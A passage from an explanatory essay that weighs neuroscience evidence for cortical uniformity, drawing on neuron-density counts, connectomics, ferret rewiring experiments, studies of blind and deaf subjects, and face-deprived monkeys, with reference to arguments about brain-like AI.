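| Rat | 108 | 104 | 108 | 108 |
| Cat | 104 | 108 | 114 | 110 |
| Macaque | 110 | 112 | 110 | 268 |
| Human | 102 | 103 | 108 | 259 |

Human cortex is thicker than mouse cortex, but its neurons are further apart, so strips of the same width contain about the same number of neurons in both species. The one exception was V1 in primates, which had about 2.5 times as many neurons per strip as other areas. In the tree shrew, a small relative of the primates, the part of V1 that receives input from one eye had 110 neurons per strip, and the part that receives input from both eyes had 193.

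These counts depend heavily on how the tissue is prepared. Rockel and colleagues at first counted fewer neurons in human V1 than in the V1 of other primates. They suspected that many small cells had not taken up the stain, so they restained the slides more deeply and found nearly as many neurons as in the other species. The count for the neighbouring visual area on the same slides stayed at about 110.

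Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons without using brain slices. They dissolve a piece of brain until only the nuclei of its cells are intact, stir the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and count the nuclei in small samples. An antibody marks the nuclei that belong to neurons. *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex* (Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues, 2008) used this method to compare nine primate species and a tree shrew, and found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface varied as much as threefold. Adding an elephant widened the range. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) gives about 11,000 neurons per square millimetre for the elephant, 80,000 for humans and 123,000 for the squirrel monkey.

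The density also varies within a single brain. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut the right hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman into 101 slices and counted the neurons in each. They found about 20,000 neurons per square millimetre at the front of the brain, up to 70,000 at the back, and more than 90,000 in V1. Density still rose from front to back when they left out the whole rear part of the cortex. The study covered only one person, and the slicing lost tissue, which they assume happened equally everywhere.

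Rockel's count looks much higher than these because of shrinkage. A strip covers 750 square micrometres of surface, so 110 neurons per strip is 147,000 per square millimetre. But Rockel and colleagues found that the tissue shrank by 18 percent in each direction during preparation. The strip therefore covered about 1,115 square micrometres of living cortex, which lowers the density to about 99,000 per square millimetre, not far above the elephant study's average for humans. Researchers still dispute how much the figure varies.

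Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated Rockel's experiment with modern sampling methods and confirmed the original result. The conflict may come partly from where researchers sampled. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* contrasts Rockel's six sites with the 141 samples that a later group took from across a baboon's cortex, and describes a gradual change over the whole cortex. Sparse sampling cannot fully explain the conflict, since Rockel's frontal site should still have given a lower count than the others.

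The dispute matters for Mountcastle's account of evolution, because if the density differs elevenfold between an elephant and a squirrel monkey, large brains did not grow simply by adding copies of one standard column. It matters much less for the claim about a common algorithm, because an area with three times as many neurons could run the same algorithm with more units, and two areas with equal numbers could run different algorithms. Both sides accept that V1, the most closely studied area, is the clearest exception in primates. This result matters most for the argument from convergence, because it counts against treating V1 as representative of the whole cortex.

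### Variations on a theme

Harris and Shepherd compare the areas of the cortex to hands and feet, or to the bones of the spine. Such structures have the same kinds of parts in the same basic arrangement, but their sizes and proportions differ to suit different work. Biologists call this relationship serial homology.

The biggest differences are in layer 4, where input arrives. In cats, layer 4 neurons in V1 already respond to edges at a particular angle, because the thalamic cells that feed them have receptive fields lying along a line. In tree shrews, separate parts of layer 4 receive signals about light and dark, and neurons respond to angle only in layers 2 and 3, where those signals are combined. In the hearing and touch areas of rodents, the timing of inhibition matters more. The genome does not have to specify all of this, because input shapes the layer. Each whisker of a rodent has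 its own cluster of cells in layer 4 of the touch area, and an animal with extra whiskers develops extra clusters. In the other layers, Harris and Shepherd found little evidence that areas differ in which classes of neuron connect to which, though many of these connections have not been tested systematically outside a few areas in rodents.

Neurons of the same class can still differ a lot in shape. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* describes work by Guy Elston and colleagues on layer 3 neurons in macaques and marmosets. In the primary visual cortex (V1), these cells have small, simply branched dendrites with few spines, the tiny protrusions that receive excitatory input. The dendrites are larger and more complex in V2, the next visual area, and larger and more complex still in areas further forward. A neuron towards the front of the cortex can therefore combine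 many more signals than its counterpart in V1.

Some of this variation follows a simple pattern. Wang (2020), in *Macroscopic gradients of synaptic excitation and inhibition in the neocortex*, argues that the strength of excitation and inhibition changes systematically across the cortex. A gradient takes little information to specify, because the genome needs to encode only a chemical signal that fades from one end of the cortex to the other and a response that depends on its concentration. The developing cortex has several such signals.

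Cell atlases, which group individual cells by the genes active in them, allow a broader comparison. *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization* (Jorstad et al., 2023) compared eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad groups of cells in all of them, though the proportions of the excitatory groups varied substantially. V1 again stood out, with an unusual ratio of excitatory to inhibitory neurons and some specialised cells of its own.

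Whether two areas have the same cells depends on how finely one sorts them, and finer groupings show larger differences. In a 2018 study of mice, Tasic and colleagues compared V1 with a frontal area involved in planning movements. Most of the inhibitory types occurred in both areas, but most of the excitatory types occurred in only one. A difference in gene activity may reflect only where the cell's output fibre goes, which would not affect how the area processes its input.

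### Wiring rules in a cubic millimetre

In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain and a record of how all its neurons fire. The MICrONS project has now come close. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, recorded the activity of about 75,000 excitatory neurons in V1 and three higher visual areas while a mouse watched films. They then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed it with electron microscopes for six months. Software traced more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, and people corrected part of the tracing by hand.

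Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to study which neurons connect among those that could. They took 148 neurons whose output fibres people had checked and compared the 4,811 neurons they connected to with two other groups: neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the fibre but formed no synapse with it, and neurons in the same region that the fibre never approached. To compare how neurons respond, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's activity and then ran it on 250 new film clips.

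Neurons that responded alike were more likely to connect. This "like-to-like" rule held within and between layers, within and between areas, and for connections from higher areas back to V1. Neurons that respond to the same kind of pattern formed more synapses with each other than the closeness of their branches could explain, but responding to overlapping parts of the scene had no such effect. Ding and colleagues also found that a neuron's partners resemble one another more than the rule for pairs predicts. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports the like-to-like pattern using different measures of similarity, but its data come from the same mouse.

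One short rule that holds in several areas is good evidence of uniformity within the visual cortex. MICrONS included no areas for hearing, movement or planning, so it cannot show that the rule holds across the whole cortex. The rule also describes only a tendency, and nobody could reconstruct the wiring from it.

Learning may even produce the rule, so the genome may not need to specify it. When Ding and colleagues trained artificial networks on a simple classification task, the networks developed the same patterns of connection, and removing like-to-like connections harmed their performance more than removing random ones. Many learning algorithms could produce these patterns, so we can't tell from the wiring which one did. The simplest, Hebbian learning, strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, and so links similar neurons almost by definition.

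Inhibitory neurons in the same tissue follow more specific rules. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that, in a map of more than 1,300 neurons, inhibitory cells fall into groups that each target a particular combination of cell types and places on those cells. A full description of the circuit would also have to include these rules, which are more detailed than the three broad classes suggest.

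### Complexity inside single neurons

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how much more complex a neuron is than a unit in an artificial network. They used a detailed simulation of a large layer 5 neuron in a rat, with thousands of synapses spread over its branches, and trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when it would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict this accurately. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 units to match a single neuron.

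Most of the difficulty came from one kind of molecule, the NMDA receptor, which lets neighbouring inputs on a branch reinforce one another. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

Gidon and colleagues (2020) found another complication in living human tissue that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* reports electrical spikes in the dendrites that were strongest when the input was just sufficient to trigger them and became weaker as the input grew. A dendrite with such spikes could respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. This operation is called exclusive-or, and a single classic model neuron, which simply adds up its inputs, cannot perform it. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated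 the operation in a computer model of the human neuron, but nobody has shown that people's neurons use it in ordinary thought.

The number of units needed to imitate a neuron is a poor measure of how much useful computation the neuron does, since a network might also need many layers to predict the splashing of a fountain. Even if neurons do use all this complexity, it adds mainly to the computation that a brain-like system needs, and little to its description length.

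### The brain outside the cortex

Most of the human brain's neurons, roughly 69 billion of about 86 billion, are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a circuit even more repetitive than that of the cortex. The same counting method gives about 16 billion for the cortex, around half the 30 billion that IEEE Spectrum reported. The cerebellum helps make movements smooth and accurate. It also exchanges signals with nearly the whole cortex, including the prefrontal areas, and contributes to thought.

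The elephant study found that mammals on average have 4.2 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. In the African elephant the ratio is ten times higher, with about 251 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 5.6 billion in the cortex. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues speculate that the animal needs the extra neurons to control its trunk. If so, a large number of neurons in a regular circuit is not enough for general intelligence, and what the circuit connects to matters a great deal.

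The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, help to select actions. *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (Byrnes, 2020) describes a common view in which the basal ganglia receive signals from across the frontal lobe, learn which patterns of activity have led to reward, and strengthen the pattern with the highest expected reward. Without them, a cortex might predict events well but have no good way to choose what to do.

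In the two-part picture that Byrnes and Marblestone defend, the steering subsystem determines what counts as a reward. Byrnes estimates in his series on brain-like AI that the learning subsystem makes up about 96 percent of the human brain by volume. The remaining few percent would contain most of the particular goals and reflexes that evolution built in.

There is good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem can produce complicated behaviour on their own. A well-fed mouse begins to eat within minutes when experimenters activate a small group of hunger neurons in its hypothalamus. Jaak Panksepp and colleagues reported in 1994 that young rats that had lost their cortex soon after birth still play-fought, although they pinned each other less often.

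The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a spider or a friend, so an inborn circuit cannot refer directly to what the cortex has learned. Byrnes and Marblestone propose a way for a crude inborn detector to attach a feeling to an abstract idea. The brainstem has its own simple visual system, which might react to small, dark things that scuttle. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict this reaction from the cortex's activity at the time. Later, the words "there's a spider on your back" activate the same learned concept, and the prediction alone is enough to cause fear.

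Each such reaction needs its own detector and response, which lengthens any list of innate goals. The cell atlases offer only weak support for a long list. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, Yao and colleagues (2023) sorted about four million cells into 5,322 clusters. The lower parts of the brain had more types of neuron than the upper parts, but those types were more closely related to one another, so a count of types overstates the difference. Siletti and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, also found great diversity outside the human cortex.

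In the two-part picture, even if the cortex is as uniform as Mountcastle proposed, the rest of the brain could still be a collection of specialised mechanisms much like the one Minsky described.

### From similar tissue to one algorithm

Within the cortex, similar wiring can have opposite effects. Harris and Shepherd describe how, when a mouse starts to run, VIP cells become more active in both the visual and the auditory cortex, where they inhibit the same other classes of cell. Yet responses to sights in the upper layers of V1 grow stronger, while responses to sounds in the auditory cortex grow weaker. Harris and Shepherd suggest that the strengths of the connections differ, and compare the two areas to an electronic circuit that can amplify or weaken a signal depending on the values of its components.

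Even a single patch of cortex can switch between opposite operations. Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations*, used light to activate chosen neurons in mouse V1 without showing the mice anything. Depending on how many neurons they activated, the surrounding circuit either filled in the rest of the matching pattern of activity or cancelled it.

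*Clustering and Principal Component Analysis as Distinct Computational Regimes* describes a model circuit that can perform two mathematically different computations, depending on how its feedback inhibition works. When inhibition makes the neurons compete until one wins, the circuit sorts its inputs into separate groups. When inhibition lets many neurons stay active together, the circuit describes each input by its position along a few main directions in which the inputs vary. Statisticians treat these as distinct methods. Someone who knew only which cells connect could not tell which one the circuit was using.

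In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean proposed that the cortex carries out many different computations. As Byrnes reports, they listed ten:

- rapid classification of what the senses detect
- recognition of complex patterns in space and time
- efficient coding of inputs
- working memory
- decision making
- routing of information
- gain control, which keeps activity within a useful range
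- sequencing of events
- representation and transformation of variables
- variable binding, which temporarily ties a particular item to a general role, such as "dog" to the subject of a sentence

Byrnes replied that one algorithm could cover the list. He proposed that the cortex builds many small models, each predicting when other models or sensory inputs will be active, and searches for a combination that fits. In this scheme, combining a model of "purple" with a model of "jar" gives a purple jar, and binding a word to its role in a sentence works the same way. He attributed much of decision making to the basal ganglia. He also accepted that the algorithm's settings differ between areas and that the genome roughly specifies the connections between them.

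Most of his replies are sketches of how one algorithm might do each task, and he has since added a warning that the essay contains mistakes. The list doesn't settle the question either, because Marcus and his colleagues described routing and gain control as common to many areas, so the ten items do not correspond to ten kinds of tissue. A single learning algorithm could also produce all ten, as with Minsky's list.

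In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly argues that this learning algorithm approximates backpropagation, the procedure that trains nearly all powerful artificial networks by calculating how much each connection contributed to an error. In his theory, the cortex continually predicts what will happen next. Many weak fibres from layer 6 carry the prediction to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus. Every 100 to 200 milliseconds, a few very strong fibres from layer 5 of a lower area fire in a burst and replace the prediction with what happened. The pulvinar sends both states back to the cortex, one after the other. Synapses grow stronger where activity rises from the prediction to the outcome and weaker where it falls, so no separate set of neurons has to signal the error.

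O'Reilly cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) on pairs of neurons in a dish. They stimulated both neurons for 200 milliseconds, ten times. When the rate rose halfway through from 25 to 50 pulses a second, the synapse became stronger, and when it fell from 50 to 25, the synapse became weaker. Constant stimulation at either rate produced no net change. The result supports O'Reilly's rule, because standard Hebbian theories predict that constant stimulation at 50 pulses a second, which involves the most activity, should strengthen the synapse most.

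A result from two neurons in a dish falls far short of showing that the whole cortex learns this way. O'Reilly also argues that no procedure other than backpropagation has produced comparably capable artificial networks. That success shows that backpropagation is sufficient for building such networks, but leaves open how the brain learns. O'Reilly's is the leading theory that the cortex learns by a single rule, yet he accepts that the output neurons of layer 5 probably have a second, faster kind of learning, in which an event can change synapses that were active several seconds earlier.

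The anatomy supports a common plan for the cortex, with the same broad classes of cell, similar connections between them, and settings that vary from area to area. These settings need not take up much space. One widely used map divides each human hemisphere into 180 areas. If each area needed 100 settings of eight bits, the total would be 18,000 bytes, less than a thousandth of the 25 million that Kurzweil allows for the brain. Finding the right values could be much harder than writing them down, since changing the connection strengths in a circuit can turn amplification into suppression. Anatomists have also not shown that every area changes with experience by the same rule, which is the kind of uniformity that matters most for building a learning system.

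## Rewiring experiments and brains that lack a sense

If all areas of the cortex learn by the same rule, an area should learn a different job when different signals reach it. Researchers have tested this by redirecting signals from the eyes, by moving pieces of cortex, and by studying people and animals that lack a sense. The best-known test, which Ng and Nielsen cite, is a series of experiments on ferrets by Mriganka Sur, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and his colleagues.

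### How signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex

Ferrets are born with very immature brains. The fibres that will carry signals from the thalamus to the cortex have not finished growing and end just beneath it. A surgeon can therefore change what those fibres will carry before they connect to the cortex.

Fibres from the retina normally run to the visual part of the thalamus and to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that helps direct the eyes. The auditory part of the thalamus receives signals from the ears and passes them to A1, the first auditory area of the cortex. In one-day-old animals, Sur's team destroyed the superior colliculus and cut the fibres that carry signals from the ears to the auditory thalamus. Some of the growing retinal fibres, which had lost one of their usual targets, connected to the auditory thalamus instead. The team left the fibres from there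 to A1 intact, so A1 received signals from the eyes through its ordinary wiring.

*Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* traces the method to Schneider's work on hamsters, which Frost extended by sending retinal fibres to the part of the thalamus that handles touch. Neurons in the hamsters' touch cortex came to respond to light and were about as selective for the angle and direction of moving edges as neurons in a normal hamster's visual cortex. The effect therefore extends beyond ferrets and beyond hearing.

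### What the auditory cortex became

A1 normally contains a map of pitch. The cochlea, in the inner ear, sorts sounds along a line from low to high, and neurons across A1 follow the same order. The retina, however, is a two-dimensional sheet. Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1990), in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that A1 in rewired ferrets contained a two-dimensional map of the visual scene. They attributed this map partly to the existing wiring from the auditory thalamus and partly to patterns of activity in the retina.

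*Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets* (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992) compared individual neurons in the rewired area with neurons in V1. Those in the rewired area were as selective for the angle and direction of edges, and the main types of V1 response occurred among them in about the same proportions. But they had larger receptive fields, responded more weakly to visual stimuli, and took longer to respond when the experimenters stimulated their inputs electrically.

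Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, then looked for an orientation map, the layout of neurons that prefer edges at different angles. They showed striped patterns to four rewired and three normal ferrets and photographed the surface of the cortex, which reflects slightly less light where neurons are active. The rewired A1 had an orientation map with pinwheels, points around which all the preferred angles are arranged like spokes. The map was coarser and less regular than V1's, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre against 4.5, and larger, less evenly spaced patches of neurons with the same preference. Within the patches, neurons were as sharply tuned to their preferred angles as those in V1. A second auditory area next to A1 developed a similar map.

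The connections within A1 had changed as well. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one point in V1, it revealed about 12 clusters of neurons with fibres running to that point. Normal A1 had about 4 clusters, but rewired A1 had 12, and these tended to lie in patches that preferred the same angle as the injected patch. The clusters also spread across the cortex in the direction typical of V1, at right angles to the usual direction in A1. The surgeons had changed only what the incoming fibres carried, so the new signals must have reshaped these connections.

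The orientation map in rewired A1 is good evidence that A1 and V1 share rules for forming circuits, but it doesn't show that ferrets build the map by learning about the visual world. V1 neurons become tuned to angles early in development, and the maps from the two eyes match even in animals whose eyes have never seen at the same time. The rewired A1 may have acquired its map in the same way, from patterns of activity from the retina, with little influence from what the ferret saw.

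### How well the ferrets saw

A map in the cortex does not prove that an animal can see. According to the Pallas lab's website, many neuroscientists expected activity in the auditory cortex to produce a sensation of sound whatever caused it, much as pressing on a closed eyelid produces flashes of light. A rewired ferret might therefore have perceived light as sound. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in ferrets with one rewired hemisphere.

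Each side of the brain receives signals mainly from the opposite half of the visual scene. The researchers trained the ferrets to go one way for a reward after a light and the other way after a sound, placing the training lights where the normal hemisphere would process them. They then showed lights where only the rewired pathway could detect them. The ferrets went the way they had learned to go after a light.

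*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes the tests that followed. Destroying the remaining visual thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference, so the animals were not relying on leftover normal vision. When the researchers destroyed the rewired primary auditory cortex (A1), responses to light on that side collapsed while responses to sound stayed good, which showed that the animals had been using the auditory cortex to see.

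The rewired ferrets could tell fine stripes from coarser ones, but their eyesight was less sharp than that of normal ferrets. Nobody tested whether the rewired pathway could recognise an object or guide an animal around an obstacle. Popular accounts often overstate the result by saying that the ferrets saw perfectly well, but in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen says only that they learned to see "at least in a rudimentary fashion". Pallas's laboratory later found that the rewiring had also impaired the auditory cortex's remaining ability to process sound.

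*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay arguing that nearly all significant mental algorithms are learned, concedes that the vision was poorer but suggests that crude surgery may have been the cause. This suggestion has some merit, because most of the fibres that reached the auditory thalamus came from retinal cells called W cells, whereas V1 normally gets most of its input from X and Y cells. A normal V1 might also have produced poor vision with the input that the rewired A1 received. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to the cortex.

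In the MIT News article *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur said that the rewired connections kept some features typical of auditory cortex, and that input does not "write on a blank slate".

### Transplants and the genes that mark out areas

Transplant experiments, which change the tissue's position as well as its input, have produced conflicting results. According to *Fate and freedom in developing neocortical circuits*, when experimenters moved visual cortex from a late rat embryo into the touch area of a newborn, the transplant developed structures like the whisker clusters, or barrels, that normally form there. In a later study, researchers grew visual-type neurons from stem cells and placed them in the motor cortex, where they kept the gene activity and connections of visual cortex.

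*Pluripotent Stem Cells for Brain Repair* describes similar work in adult mice with damaged visual cortex. Grafts of visual-type neurons grew long fibres to the usual targets of the visual cortex, including the thalamus and midbrain, when placed in the visual cortex but not when placed in the motor cortex. Tissue from fetal mice gave the same result.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments tested different things. The rat experiment tested whether incoming fibres could organise the transplanted tissue. The stem-cell experiments tested mainly which genes stayed active in the new cells and where those cells sent their own fibres. Signals from the senses may shape how an area arranges its inputs, while genes largely determine where it sends its outputs. If so, a visual area could learn to process touch and still send the results to the regions that normally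 receive visual information.

Genes begin to distinguish areas of the cortex before sensory signals reach it. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes the developing cortex as a layered sheet that starts out largely uniform. Proteins that switch genes on and off, along with chemical signals that fade with distance, divide it into regions. Neural activity then helps form the finer structures within each area, such as the barrels.

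One of these proteins, COUP-TF1, is scarce at the front of the cortex and plentiful at the back. In mice without a working copy of its gene, the sensory areas are small and lie too far back. When experimenters supply another of the proteins, FGF8, in the wrong place, an extra area resembling the primary touch area can develop. The thalamus also has markers, and the auditory thalamus keeps its characteristic gene activity even after surgeons cut off its normal input. By these measures, Sur's ferrets therefore still had an auditory thalamus and an auditory cortex, although both now carried visual signals.

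Studies of blind opossums support the same conclusion. Short-tailed opossums are born so early that researchers can remove their eyes before the eyes connect to the brain. When these animals become adults, neurons throughout what would have been visual cortex respond to sound or touch. V1 is smaller than normal, but it is in the usual place and anatomists can still recognise it under a microscope.

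Chemical gradients add little to the description length of the cortex, but they give it a rough plan from the start. This plan could explain why areas occupy similar positions in everyone, which Nielsen considered as possible evidence against a simple algorithm. Reading shows that a function can have a consistent location without having genes of its own. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for evolution to have built a reading area, yet a patch of cortex that responds to written words lies in nearly the same place in most readers. The gradients and long-range connections may make that spot the most suitable, and experience then trains it to recognize words.

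### Braille, echoes and pictures on the tongue

Blind people provide the main human evidence, because a large part of their cortex never receives its usual input. In the 1990s, brain scans of blind people reading Braille showed activity in the visual cortex, including V1. This activity might have been a useless by-product, so researchers disrupted it with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends brief magnetic pulses into the brain. Stimulating the back of the head doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille, compared with pulses into the air. The same stimulation had no effect on sighted people identifying raised letters by touch.

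A woman who had been blind from birth and had read Braille fluently since childhood had strokes on both sides of the brain that destroyed much of her visual cortex. She could still feel that the dots were there, but she could no longer read them. A single patient proves little about people in general, and the damage was not confined to V1. But the case does not have the main weakness of magnetic stimulation, which can spread beyond its target.

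Other evidence comes from people who perceive the world in unusual ways. Some blind people click their tongues and find their way by the echoes. Lore Thaler and her colleagues scanned two such people in 2011 and found more activity in the visual cortex when they heard recordings with echoes than when they heard recordings without echoes. Sensory substitution devices do something similar. One turns a camera's picture into a pattern of weak electrical pulses on the tongue, and with practice blind users can make out simple shapes. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats echolocation in particular as evidence that the brain can assemble its areas into entirely new systems.

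People can learn to use signals that evolution did not prepare them for. But the tongue device conveys its picture through the normal sense of touch, so a user could learn to interpret it without any area of the cortex changing its function. The activity in the visual cortex is more relevant but also more disputed.

### Are the abilities new?

Tamar Makin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, and John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, argue that scientists have misread nearly all of this evidence. In their view, the cortex strengthens abilities it already has, and no area takes on a new kind of work. They would accept that an area has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it does not perform in ordinary animals, and thereby contributes to behaviour.

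They agree that the ferrets' A1 received a new input and developed new responses, but their objection is about the ferrets' behaviour. A ferret only had to detect a light to choose between the two rewards, and an auditory area already detects signals. Telling fine stripes from coarse ones takes more than detection, but it still does not require the animal to judge the angle of an edge. An orientation map seems suited to that judgement, but nobody has shown that the ferrets used the map.

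Even the visual input may not have been entirely new to the auditory cortex. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that in normal ferrets, 15 to 20 percent of neurons in the primary auditory areas respond to visual stimuli, as do around half or more in higher auditory areas. But these inputs are probably too weak or scattered to explain the orientation map. When Sharma and colleagues showed two normal ferrets the same kind of striped patterns, they detected no visual response in A1.

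Makin and Krakauer make a better case against the usual reading of the studies of blind people. Most of the activity occurs in higher visual areas, which also respond to touch or sound in people who can see. These areas also seem to respond to the same kinds of things in blind and sighted people. For example, an area that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people to hands they feel and, after long training with a sensory substitution device, to body shapes the device conveys. When sighted people learn to read Braille by touch, they too activate the visual area for written words. When researchers used magnetic stimulation, pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading more than pulses over the touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex had merely become extra touch cortex.

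Deaf cats show the pattern more clearly, because experimenters can switch off a small area of the brain by cooling it. One study compared three deaf cats with three hearing cats and found that the deaf cats were better at locating lights far to the side and at detecting movement. Cooling an area that normally locates sounds removed the advantage in locating lights but not the advantage in detecting movement, which disappeared when a different auditory area was cooled. Cooling the primary auditory cortex (A1) had no significant effect on vision. Each higher area had apparently kept its function but applied it to vision instead of hearing.

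This may not require different algorithms in different areas. An area that sends its output to the circuits that turn the head helps locate things, whichever sense supplies the information. The findings in deaf cats therefore fit Mountcastle's view that connections determine an area's job, but not the idea that any area can learn any job.

Makin and Krakauer also discuss children who were born with dense cataracts and had them removed as late as age 12. Some could see at once, and even fell for an illusion in which converging lines make one bar look longer than another. If other senses had taken over their visual cortex, they should have needed time before they could see. But cataracts let some light through, so these children's visual cortex may never have been completely without visual input.

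Some evidence conflicts with Makin and Krakauer's claim that primary areas such as A1 and V1 hardly respond to other senses even after lifelong deprivation. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, recorded from 132 neurons in the core auditory cortex of three ferrets that had lost much of their hearing when young. Of these neurons, 72 percent responded to touch, compared with 1 percent in hearing ferrets. The fibres reaching the area came from essentially the same sources as in hearing animals, so the touch signals seem to have arrived through existing auditory pathways. Makin and Krakauer could call this a strengthening of old connections, but the area is still doing something quite different from before.

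The disagreement continued in 2024, when Elizabeth Saccone, Mengyu Tian and Marina Bedny argued that young cortex is flexible enough to take on unrelated functions. They pointed to studies in which the visual cortex of people born blind responds to the grammar of sentences, which is hard to describe as the area doing its usual visual work with input from another sense. They proposed that long-range connections from the frontal and parietal lobes bring this information to the visual cortex, and that an area's inherited connections limit but do not fully determine what it becomes. Makin and Krakauer had already objected that experiments on such complex tasks allow many other explanations.

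Makin and her colleagues have since scanned three adults before an arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. The map of the missing hand in the brain's touch and movement areas stayed largely the same. This finding seriously weakens the popular idea that neighbouring body parts take over the brain area that served a lost limb, but we can learn little from it about newborns, for which the case for flexibility was always strongest.

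### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Faces are a good test of how much evolution builds into the brain. Monkeys and people both have patches of cortex that respond much more to faces than to other objects, and these patches are in similar places in each member of a species. Recognising faces matters enough to social animals that natural selection might well have produced a special mechanism for it.

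Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see a face. Their caretakers wore welding masks, but the monkeys could see hands and ordinary objects. Brain scans later showed that the monkeys had no face patches. They had patches that responded to hands, and the maps of the visual scene across their visual cortex were normal. When the researchers showed them photographs of other monkeys and people, the monkeys looked mostly at the hands, whereas normally raised monkeys looked mostly at the faces.

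Monkeys therefore need to see faces for their face patches to develop or survive, but the overall map of the visual scene is present at birth. Arcaro and colleagues suggest that this map is enough to explain where the patches end up. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces repeatedly activate the part of the map that handles the centre of gaze, and the neurons there specialise in them. Livingstone's group had earlier trained young monkeys to recognise sets of artificial shapes, and the monkeys developed patches for these too, in similar places in each animal.

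A genome that specified a coarse map and a learning rule would need no separate instructions for faces, hands and letters, so these results favour a short description of the higher visual areas. However, something has to make a young animal look at faces, and the evidence about what does so is mixed. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that monkeys he had kept from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months still preferred photographs of faces to those of other objects. If Sugita is right, an inborn preference directs the animal's attention and the cortex learns from what the animal then sees. Byrnes and Marblestone propose this division of labour between the steering and learning subsystems.

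### How far the results reach

The two areas in the ferret experiments, A1 and V1, were already much alike before the rewiring. Both amplify signals from the thalamus through connections among neighbouring neurons and arrange them in maps. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferrets' vision by proposing, as Sur's team had also suggested, that the primary sensory areas carry out similar operations on whatever reaches them. They wrote their review to attack the idea of a flexible cortex, but this explanation supports a limited form of cortical uniformity.

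The evidence supports the claim that sensory areas share principles of development and probably of learning. This gives some support to the premise that the visual cortex is representative of the rest of the cortex, but only for the other sensory areas. The stronger claim, that any piece of cortex can do the work of any other, does not fit the results from the transplants, the deaf cats or the rewired ferrets, which had poorer maps.

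Injuries to babies' brains suggest that language, too, can move only to certain areas. When a stroke around the time of birth destroys the language areas on the left side of the brain, some children still learn to speak normally. Scans show that they use the matching areas on the right, which already take part in language in healthy people. Most babies who have such strokes are left with lasting disabilities, so the young brain does not simply reassign lost functions to whatever tissue remains.

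Apart from the disputed findings on grammar in blind people, none of this evidence bears directly on how the cortex produces reasoning or language. The prefrontal cortex, which matters most for planning, lacks much of the structure that A1 and V1 share. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows whether signals from the eyes would organise it in the same way.

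## Comparing the visual cortex across mammals

Cats, monkeys and several other mammals normally have orientation maps in V1 like the one that grew in the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets. The maps have nearly the same statistics even in some species that are only distantly related. No other possible case of convergent evolution in the cortex has been measured as precisely, which makes the maps a good test of the premise that similar visual systems arose independently.

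### Mapping the preferred angles

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel pushed an electrode straight down through a cat's V1 and found that the neurons along its path preferred edges at similar angles. They concluded that V1 consists of columns, each with its own preferred angle. According to *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, later recordings at more closely spaced points showed that the preferred angle changes gradually across the surface. Optical imaging, the method that Sharma and colleagues used on the rewired ferrets, then revealed the whole pattern, including the pinwheels.

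As Ibbotson and Jung explain in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex* (2020), researchers shine red or green light on the exposed cortex while the animal views striped patterns. Active regions look darker because they hold more blood or more deoxygenated blood. The method resolves details about 50 micrometres across, so it shows small groups of neurons rather than single cells.

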